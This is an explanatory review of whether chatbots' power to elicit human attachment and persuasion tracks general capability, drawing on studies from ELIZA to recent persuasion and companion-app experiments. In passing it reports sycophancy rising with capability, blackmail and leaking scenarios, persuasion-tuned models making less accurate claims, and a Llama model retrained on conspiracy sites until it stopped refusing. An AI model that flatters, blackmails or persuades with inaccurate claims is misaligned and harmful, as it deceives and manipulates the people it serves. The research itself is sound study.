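# Why language models' power to elicit human attachment scales separately from their general capability

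## What would it mean for attachment and general capability to scale separately?

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users mourned the older model. One wrote "I don't care if your new model is smarter" in a post that Lai (2026) collected for *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Developers compare these models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks, and scores have climbed steeply for years. Over the same years, some users have come to confide in the models, rely on them and miss them. If that attachment grows with capability, rising benchmark scores give advance warning of it. If it doesn't, a small or cheap model could draw strong attachment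 despite unremarkable scores on every capability test. But "scaling separately" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Terms

Attachment here means a user's felt bond with an AI system, and attachment elicitation is how strongly a system produces that bond in its users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured attachment by having people talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. Each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, that they wished they could bring problems to the AI between sessions, that they felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts, and that the AI understood them. Measuring attachment elicitation requires human participants and usually takes weeks.

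Relationship-seeking behaviour is what the model does to build a bond with the user. Kirk and colleagues include humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Researchers can score this behaviour quickly from transcripts, but a higher score does not always mean stronger attachment. In the same study, attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking model and was lower with the most intense one.

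Warmth is how friendly, caring and empathetic the replies seem to a reader. For example, the rewriting instructions in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) were to acknowledge the person's feelings, offer reassurance, write as one would to a close friend, and keep the facts unchanged. A stranger can judge a reply warm without feeling any bond. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, classes warmth as persona style, along with humour and curiosity, rather than as one of its ten scored capabilities. Persuasiveness is how far a message or conversation moves people's stated opinions, compared with a control group. A model might change someone's mind about tax policy in five minutes without that person becoming attached to it.

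Scale here means the size of a model or the amount of computation used to train it. Post-training is the stage after the initial learning from text, in which the developer shapes how the model behaves in conversation. It can give two models of the same scale very different manners.

General capability is the common factor behind a model's scores on many tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The term is useful because models that do well on one such test usually do well on the rest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, finds 79% for 96 model configurations on twelve. But a single number leaves out some differences between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component accounts for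 90% of the variation among 19 models, yet finds almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a hard general-knowledge test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions an analysis with a second component nicknamed "Claudiness" because strong coding with weak vision and mathematics is common among Anthropic's Claude models. So one company's approach to building models can appear as a separate dimension even on ordinary skill tests.

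### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The simplest reading is that, among the models available at a given time, general capability does not help predict which ones people will bond with. An experiment would support this if it randomly assigned people to many models and found that their attachment scores were unrelated to the models' capability. A consistent correlation, positive or negative, would count against it, particularly if it also held among a single developer's models and among models released within the same few months.

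Attachment could also depend on capability only up to a point. A program has to be able to hold a conversation before most people would miss it, but beyond that, further skill at physics or coding may add nothing. If so, attachment should rise steeply with capability among weak systems and stay flat among strong ones. Attachment that kept climbing among the strongest models, with post-training held the same, would be evidence against this. If attachment does level off, researchers will find a positive correlation with capability only when they include some very weak models.

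A third claim is that someone can raise or lower attachment without changing capability. This can be tested by changing one model's manner and measuring both again. Kirk and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, using a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken one behaviour. Across the five settings they gave to participants, from cold to very warm, most of twelve benchmarks stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model. Yet people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness at the end of each week than people who talked to the distant versions, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. It would count against the claim if every change that moved attachment also moved the benchmarks, and on this evidence that is not so. But attachment and capability could still rise together across the models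 developers actually build, just as taller people tend to weigh more even though a person can gain weight without growing taller.

Finally, attachment might rise with capability, but more slowly than other skills do. This would be supported if, across models of increasing scale with identical post-training, attachment rose slightly while scores in mathematics or coding rose sharply. The claim would be wrong if attachment stayed flat or rose as steeply as the other scores. These rates are hard to compare because a point of sadness on a questionnaire and a percentage of correct answers have no common unit. One workable approach is to calculate, for each test, how much of the spread between models each tenfold increase in training computation accounts for.

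People use "scales separately" for both slow growth and zero correlation, although the two contradict each other. Adjustability is compatible with all three of the other meanings.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All four claims have a further ambiguity in them. A capability is what a model can do when somebody prompts or trains it to; a propensity is what it tends to do by default. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability, the chance of success on a task follows an S-shaped curve,

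P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness of the step from failure to success. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising past a lower limit and one falling past an upper limit, and rescale the result so that its peak is 1. The product is a hump, and a model with too little or too much of the tendency does badly. A very cautious model and a reckless one can both fail a question about which bet to take, for instance, with nothing wrong with their arithmetic. The paper's own example closest to this subject is a system with high communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills would suggest. In their experiments, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

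A model that denies having feelings and steers lonely users toward friends would probably elicit little attachment when tested with its default behavior. That result describes the model's propensity, not the most attachment it could elicit. The same model might elicit a great deal if instructed to play a devoted companion. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the coldest and warmest partners were the same Llama model, with the same steering vector subtracted for the coldest and added for the warmest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly considers most risk evaluations biased toward underestimating the worst case.

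The attachment a model elicits by default could be unrelated to its capability, while the most attachment a determined operator could make it elicit rises with capability. That combination is quite plausible. Developers set the default in post-training for commercial and safety reasons that have little to do with how capable the model is, whereas a stronger model would probably be better at staying in character for months and picking up on what a user leaves unsaid.

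### The capabilities correlation, step by step

The snapshot claim can be tested with a standard tool. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built it in *Safetywashing* to find out whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. The title refers to passing off capability gains as progress on safety. The method works for any test with scores from many models, which could include a test of attachment.

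Start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark; Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and twelve benchmarks. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores does not swamp the others. Then find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. Each model's weighted sum is its capabilities score. In their data this one component held 70.8% of the variation among chat models. The last step is to rank the models by capabilities score, rank them again on the test in question, and compute Spearman's correlation between the two rankings:

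ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the gap between a model's two ranks and n the number of models. It runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order), and Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage.

Here is the calculation for five invented models with invented scores. "Attachment" is the average sadness, from 0 to 100, that users report when a week of conversations ends. Rank 1 is the lowest score.

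| Invented model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Capabilities score (rank) | Attachment (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 40 | 20 | 30 | −2.45 (1) | 30 (1) |
| Birch | 50 | 40 | 40 | −0.82 (2) | 55 (5) |
| Cedar | 60 | 30 | 50 | −0.40 (3) | 48 (4) |
| Dogwood | 70 | 50 | 70 | +1.63 (4) | 35 (2) |
| Elm | 80 | 60 | 60 | +2.05 (5) | 42 (3) |

The first component gives the three benchmarks nearly equal weights (0.59, 0.57 and 0.57) and explains 91% of the variation. Elm's rescaled scores of 1.41, 1.41 and 0.71 have a weighted sum of 2.05. The rank gaps are 0, 3, 1, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.10, or 10%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. Attachment looks unrelated to capability on these numbers.

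Ren and colleagues found that the correlation with capabilities varied widely between tests. It was 82.2% for ETHICS, which asks models to recognise everyday moral considerations. For a test of sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, it was −66.8% on a scale where higher is safer, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The paper suggests that capability predicts scores on tests of moral knowledge but not on tests of propensity, while warning readers not to rely on this distinction without measuring. The warning deserves more weight than the suggestion, because sycophancy is a propensity and it correlated strongly with capability, though in the unwelcome direction. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, had a correlation of 62.1%. Among those models, all from 2024 or earlier, people's preferences in brief comparisons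 therefore followed capability fairly well, but preferring a reply is very different from being attached to the model that wrote it.

The correlation depends only on the order of the scores, not on how steeply they rise. If the five invented models had scored 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 on attachment, in order of capability, the correlation would be 100% even though the rise was trivial. Testing for slow growth therefore requires looking at the slope. The correlation can also be zero when attachment rises with capability and then falls. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good. If people filled in a questionnaire at random, their answers wouldn't correlate with anything, and a careless reader could take that for proof that attachment scales separately.

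### How a correlation across models can mislead

Removing Aster from the invented table changes the correlation from +0.10 to −0.80. With five models, 10 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative, so a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

Small samples of real models can also produce misleading correlations. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on up to 22 models from nine developers. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off in which models that were better at recognising harmless records of agent behaviour as harmless also carried out more of a harmful task when asked (ρ = −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter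 of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. Noisy tests probably weren't the cause, since both benchmarks ranked the models almost identically when the researchers resampled the questions. The problem was the small number of models. Studies of attachment will seldom have even 18, because they need weeks of human participation for each model.

The 18 models are also not independent cases, because models from one company share training data, post-training methods and house rules. Leaving out one developer at a time moved that same correlation anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. Wang and colleagues also compared capability within each company with how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation was +0.71 for five Anthropic models and +0.59 for eight from OpenAI, but −0.90 for five Qwen models and −1.00 for four from Mistral. The average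 over six developers, −0.14, describes none of them well. The separate figures are also uncertain, since four models would land in exactly reversed order by chance one time in 24. For attachment, the lack of independence is probably the most serious problem, because a company that chooses a warm persona is likely to give it to both its large and small models.

Release dates also complicate the comparison. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Any two things that rise over time will correlate, even if they are unrelated, so a changing fashion in chatbot personalities would be enough to produce a correlation with capability. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release window.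 Adjusting for release date statistically is less reliable, since newer models really are more capable and the adjustment removes some of the variation being studied.

Correlations can also go out of date. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, capability and good conduct in the blackmail and leaking scenarios correlated at −0.44 across 21 models from 2024–25. The correlation was −0.16 after adding 19 other models, many of them newer, and +0.07 among those 19 alone. These estimates are uncertain enough that the change may be due to chance, but a correlation from an older set of models is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

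The choice of score can affect whether a trait appears to scale with general capability. On one of the audited benchmarks, the correlation with a general-knowledge test was +0.71 when the researchers credited correct verdicts on both safe and unsafe records, but +0.16 when they credited only those on safe records, using the same set of model answers. Attachment can be scored in at least as many ways. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models raised sadness at parting by 6 points but willingness to share personal thoughts by only 2.5. Pooling the two measures, or picking one without saying so, could therefore change a study's conclusion about whether attachment follows capability.

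## How little capability does a machine need for people to become attached to it?

If attachment depends on capability only up to a point, that point seems to be very low. In the 1960s, the inventor of a program that did little more than rearrange users' sentences reported that people became emotionally involved with it. Care-home residents have reported attachment to a robot dog that couldn't hold a conversation, and many people have kept returning to chatbots that run on old or small models. But much of this evidence measures something other than attachment, and some of it suggests that more capability does help.

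### ELIZA

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that carried on a typed conversation. It searched each of the user's sentences for a keyword, matched the sentence against a template for that keyword, and put the pieces into a stock reply. One template was (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reply rule, WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU, inserts the third piece, so the user reads "What makes you think I hate you". A made-up verb in place of "hate" would have worked too. If the program found no keyword, it typed a general remark such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had said earlier.

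The best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without losing the patient's confidence. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Users therefore supplied the understanding that the program lacked. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) reports that first-time users were also told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in the patient's role throughout. When they left that role, the replies quickly got worse.

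In the same article, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who knew she was talking to a machine, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. Berry and Ciston (2024) quote his 1976 book, where he described being startled by "how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved. Wanting privacy is consistent with a willingness to share personal thoughts, which is one sign of attachment. But a few sentences are hardly enough for a bond to form, and Weizenbaum didn't report whether she came back to the program or missed it. He also didn't count the users who felt nothing. Berry and Ciston found differing drafts and hand-edited records of ELIZA's sample conversation in the archives, so the published version probably makes the program look more fluent than it was.

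### Polite students and a robot dog

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University developed the theory that "computers are social actors", meaning that people automatically apply social rules to computers even though they know computers have no feelings. In their 1994 politeness experiment, students read 20 facts on a desktop computer and took a test, after which the computer displayed praise for its own teaching. Ten students then rated its performance on that same machine, and ten did so on an identical machine in another room. Although the program had no voice or face and never used the word "I", the first group gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10 and the second group 4.5, much as people rate someone's work more kindly when that person asks them.

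The result may not hold today. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar argues that people respond this way only to technology that is still new to them. If that is right, the minimum capability needed rises as people get used to machines, and a program that impressed people in 1966 might bore them now. Heyselaar also mentions the possibility that people today assume computers share data and were therefore polite in both rooms. In any case, being polite to a machine doesn't show attachment to it, since people are also polite to strangers.

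Some research on robot pets measures attachment with questionnaires. Banks and colleagues (2008) had either a living dog or AIBO, Sony's robot dog, visit care-home residents in the United States for half an hour a week over eight weeks. A later review, *Trends and Effectiveness of ICT Interventions for the Elderly to Reduce Loneliness*, reports significant attachment in both groups. General attachment averaged 23.1 for the robot and 25.5 for the dog, and scores for the pet as a substitute for people were 13.4 for the robot and 16.5 for the dog. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, but with only 12 or 13 residents in each, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

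The AIBO study's design is also uncertain, because the same review describes a randomised trial with 38 residents, while another, *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing*, lists 42 residents and no randomisation. A third review, *How do "robopets" impact the health and well‐being of residents*, combined the AIBO study with one of Paro, a robot seal, and found no statistically significant overall effect on loneliness. The attachment scores still suggest that a machine with a body to stroke can elicit attachment without conversation, though a chatbot has to rely on its words.

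### XiaoIce

Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014, and its designers wanted users to form long-term emotional connections with it. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes its persona as an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic and affectionate. The designers measured success mainly by the average number of conversation turns per session, calculated across millions of users, usually over one to six months. This average rose from 5 for the first version to 23 for the fourth, released in August 2016. Conversations between humans averaged 9 turns in Microsoft's own study.

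XiaoIce reached an average of 23 turns per conversation before its designers added a neural network that could compose replies, in the fifth version in 2017. Earlier versions picked replies from a database of existing text, and even in 2018, 70% of replies came from XiaoIce's own past conversations. This is very little capability by the standards of current language models. But Microsoft also added voice, image recognition and dozens of special-purpose skills as the average rose, so personality alone can't explain the increase.

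Turns per session is also an awkward measure because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a conversation. They argue that averaging over months corrects for this because bored users stop talking to the bot. This is only partly convincing, since users who leave no longer contribute sessions to the average. The measure can also miss important changes. When Microsoft tested a new empathy component on the social network Weibo, turns per session did not change significantly, but active users grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

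The paper's most direct evidence of attachment is the history of one user. He began by trying out XiaoIce's features. After seven weeks he was talking to it almost every day, and two weeks later he preferred it whenever he needed someone to talk to. That looks like attachment, but Microsoft chose the example and gives no figure for how common such users were.

### The Chai experiments

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The company's paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that separates the choice of replies from the model that writes them. The researchers started with a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and other literature. GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They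 then trained much smaller reward models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to predict how a user would react to a reply.

The training labels took almost no effort to collect, because the app already logged whether a user had sent another message or pressed the button for a different reply. In live use, GPT-J typically wrote four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. GPT-J itself did not change, so any gain came from choosing better among replies it could already write.

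In the main test, Chai followed separate groups of new users for 30 days. Each group got one of three 124-million-parameter reward models or none. The changes below are relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
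| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. They are also relative, so if 10 in 100 users would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, a 30.3% increase means about 13 in 100. That is still a large effect for a component with about a fiftieth of the chatbot's parameters.

In Chai's test, the reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention, so XiaoIce's turns per session may be a poor guide to whether people come back. Retention is also a poor guide to attachment, because people return to an app out of habit, boredom or curiosity. Chai's users could switch between characters during the test, so someone active on day 30 may not have been returning to the same companion. The experiment did not measure whether anyone would be sad to lose their companion.

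Other tests in the paper suggest that training and product design matter. Without a reward model, conversations with Pygmalion, a differently fine-tuned version of GPT-J, lasted about 16% longer than those with Chai's own version. Adding one second of delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%, which could put a larger model at a disadvantage if it takes longer to answer.

All of these results come from the company that sells the app, and the paper reads like an unfinished draft. Some numbers appear only as "X%", and the abstract's figure of up to 70% longer conversations isn't in any of the tables. The 30-day results are more reliable because they come from a comparison with a control group and include margins of error.

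In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Chai combined three models with 6, 6 and 13 billion parameters by picking one at random to write each reply. Every model saw the whole conversation, including the others' replies. Over 30 days, users spent more time with this blend than with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the paper lists at 175 billion parameters, and more of them came back. The blend needed about a twentieth of the computation. Lu and colleagues attribute these results to the variety that comes from mixing models with different strengths.

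This is also a company's claim about its own product, and the paper gives the size of each user group as 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another. The comparison also favoured the small models, because Chai had fine-tuned all three on conversations and filtered their replies with a reward model, while the paper describes no such tuning for GPT-3.5. The result shows that a well-tuned set of small models could retain users better than a much larger general-purpose model, but not whether it would have done so if both had received the same tuning.

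### Model sizes in more recent companion apps

The Chai models are now several generations old. Some newer evidence comes from reposts of the company blog of Character.AI, a large service for talking to invented characters. In November 2025, Ellis (2025) described the company's in-house Kaiju models as coming in three sizes, the smallest with 13 billion parameters and the next with 34 billion. *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining* (Kim, 2025) reports that the company had moved to open-source base models by December, so its users may now be talking to models of different sizes.

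A major companion service was still developing modest-sized models well after much larger ones existed. Cost is probably a big part of the reason, since the company designed Kaiju to handle millions of interactions a day. Size is also an imperfect measure of capability, because a 13-billion-parameter model from 2025 is likely to be considerably more capable than one from 2023. These figures therefore don't show that 2023 levels of capability are enough for companion apps.

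### Does capability above the minimum add anything?

A low minimum is compatible with attachment that keeps rising. Cheap wine can make people drunk, and stronger wine still does it faster.

*Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots* (2025) found that people were more attached to living dogs than to AIBO robot dogs by about one standard deviation, a large difference. That comparison included only 18 people, and the study's main statistical model found no significant effect. But 79% of 38 questionnaire responses also rated robot dogs as worse companions. AIBO may elicit some attachment while leaving plenty of room for more. Living dogs also differ from AIBO in warmth, smell and much else besides capability, so the gap doesn't show how much attachment a smarter robot would elicit.

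Chai's data weakly suggest that scale helps. Individually, all three small models had significantly lower engagement than GPT-3.5 despite their extra tuning, and only the blend beat it. But among the small models, the one with 13 billion parameters did slightly worse on the engagement measures than Chai's own model with 6 billion. Four models with different training can't settle whether scale helps, but the paper supports separate scaling less strongly than its headline suggests.

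Irvine and colleagues also varied the size of the reward model, which predicts users' reactions, while keeping the chatbot fixed. A tenfold increase in the reward model's parameters added about 5 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in its training data, which recorded how users had behaved, added about 11. The benefit of size seemed to level off at the largest sizes, since the gain was 33% with both 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. These results cover only conversation length, which corresponded poorly to retention in Chai's longer test.

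None of these studies compared attachment to models of very different capability while keeping the persona, interface and response speed the same. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues did not make this comparison either. It used a single 70-billion-parameter model, which is far more capable than any plausible minimum for attachment.

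## Do larger and more capable models persuade better?

Persuasion experiments have compared models of many sizes with identical post-training, which the attachment studies have not done. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gain from size was small compared with what training and instructions can add. Persuasiveness, like attachment, depends on how people react to a model, so persuasion research can show whether such reactions necessarily increase with scale.

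### Written messages

In an early large test, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models each write three short messages on each of ten US policy issues, for a total of 720. They then asked 25,982 US adults how much they agreed with one of the policies. Some people first read a model's message, some read one by a human researcher, and a control group read nothing. The researchers gave every open base model the same fine-tuning so that differences in post-training wouldn't confuse the comparison. They tested two commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, as their developers had trained them.

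A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26 points (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87), so a tenfold increase in size adds about 2.9 points.

The gains from size diminish sharply. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and the next 2.9 points take another 90 billion. In direct comparisons, the largest models did worse than the fitted line predicts. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The line predicts a gap of about 4.7 points between them if Opus has 300 billion parameters, the size the researchers assumed for commercial models. Either the gains had levelled off among the largest models or the comparisons between single models were too noisy to detect them. The experiment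 doesn't show which, because curved fits did not describe the data significantly better than the straight one.

The larger models seem to have done better mainly because they made fewer basic mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages on whether they were legible, stayed on the issue and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated persuasive effect, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, the coefficient for model size shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

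The adjustment explains the effect of size. Larger models persuaded better because they were more likely to write a coherent argument for the right side, and Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already did so every time. If that is the whole explanation, persuasiveness depends on capability only up to a point, and models had passed that point by early 2024. However, the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the score rises so closely with size that their effects are hard to separate.

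### Conversations

A 200-word message may be too short for a better model to be more persuasive, so Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had people talk to the models. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The models were instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the persuasive effect is the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

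To measure the effect of scale, the researchers compared 17 base models whose training computation varied more than a thousandfold. They gave some of the open models identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The others kept their developers' post-training.

| Models | Gain in persuasion per tenfold increase in training computation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
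| Open models with identical post-training | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The estimate from models with identical post-training is the clearest evidence that scale itself matters. The largest of these models, Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, took about 5,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest, so the slope implies a difference of about 6.8 points between them. Some of that difference may again come from very small models failing to keep track of a conversation.

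Among the models post-trained by their developers, scale and persuasiveness show no reliable relationship. With only a handful of these models, the interval for the slope is wide enough to include both zero and the slope of the identically trained models. But the difference between the two slopes was statistically significant, so noise is not the only explanation. Differences in post-training can hide the effect of scale or be mistaken for it. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o achieved larger shifts than smaller models did, but their post-training was also very different, so size may not be the reason.

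OpenAI's models give the clearest example that training a model with more computation doesn't always make it more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.05), although outside estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 used about 5 times as much training computation as GPT-4o, and Grok-3 about 12 times as much. In a direct comparison, it was also 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the researchers treat as equal in scale but different in post-training.

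The pooled slope is 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, so the 3.50-point gap corresponds to 3.50 / 1.59 = 2.2 tenfold increases. New post-training therefore added as much persuasiveness as the slope predicts from about 160 times (10^2.2) the computation. This figure is very rough. The slope's interval gives a range from 44 to almost 1,900 times, and the calculation extends the line far beyond the models that the researchers tested. OpenAI also hasn't published what changed between the two versions. But even 44 times the computation would be a very large increase, and OpenAI got the equivalent within eight months.

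### Training a model to persuade

In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models specifically to persuade. Supervised fine-tuning taught a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers also used a reward model to pick each reply, as in Chai's companion app, but from at least 12 candidates. They trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion.

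The reward model increased the persuasiveness of two open Llama models by an average of 2.32 points. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that people can fine-tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

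That conclusion is only partly right. Fine-tuning the small model had almost no effect. The gain came from the reward model, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o that read every conversation and picked the replies. The experiment therefore shows only that the model writing the replies can be small, not the whole system. Chai's reward models were far smaller, but they predicted engagement rather than changes of opinion.

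Reward models helped the commercial models less, adding 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that heavy post-training makes a model's candidate replies more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Tailoring arguments to the individual also did little. Giving the models personal information, such as a participant's age, party and reasons for their view, added 0.43 points on average, and no method of using this information added more than one point. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the version accepted by *Science*, reports a corresponding effect of 8.5 points without personalisation, so tailoring increased it by about a twentieth.

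A later experiment found that supervised fine-tuning does work. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied, then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation to train it to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political questions, which were either from one of these three stages, from GPT-4, or neutral.

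| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same model after persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning raised the effect by 0.30 standard deviations, a fairly small but clear gain. Preference optimisation added no significant gain, perhaps because it reused the data from the previous stage. The gain from fine-tuning doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier null result, because the models in the earlier study could already hold an ordinary conversation, whereas this one had just been trained to imitate conspiracy websites. Part of what fine-tuning taught it may just have been how to write a focused argument.

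GPT-4's result here is hard to trust, so the 8-billion-parameter model's easy win over it is not strong evidence that training matters more than scale. GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the most persuasive messages in the 2024 experiment. Dalmiere and colleagues also report a supplementary analysis in which GPT-4 beats neutral text among people with low, middling and high initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages for GPT-4 and neutral text.

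### Facts, length and accuracy

Conversational models seem to persuade largely through the number of factual claims they make. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling, moral appeals, and supplying facts and evidence. Telling a model to supply facts worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional factual claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among the developers' own models.

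In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that leading models beat 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When limited to the debaters' length and speed, the AI became 4.2 points less persuasive and only tied with debaters who had received coaching. It also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

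This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the restriction also changed message length and speed. Limiting length and speed still reduced these models' persuasiveness by more than the 3.50-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Reply length and speed are partly product decisions, so a company could make the same model more or less persuasive without changing its knowledge.

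The restricted AI, which used the same models with a different style, was less persuasive but seemed more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. People felt less understood by it (−6.8) and enjoyed the conversation less (−6.4), but the largest drops were in how much they had learned and how strong they found its arguments. Since the models seemed more human as they became less persuasive, persuasiveness may be a poor proxy for how much attachment a model elicits, though none of these ratings measures attachment.

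Capability could still help a model persuade by giving it more facts to use. Among the identically trained models in the 2025 study, larger ones made more accurate claims. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also about 12.5 points less accurate overall than those of the less persuasive August 2024 version. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 points. More than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in one experiment were inaccurate, roughly the same share as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

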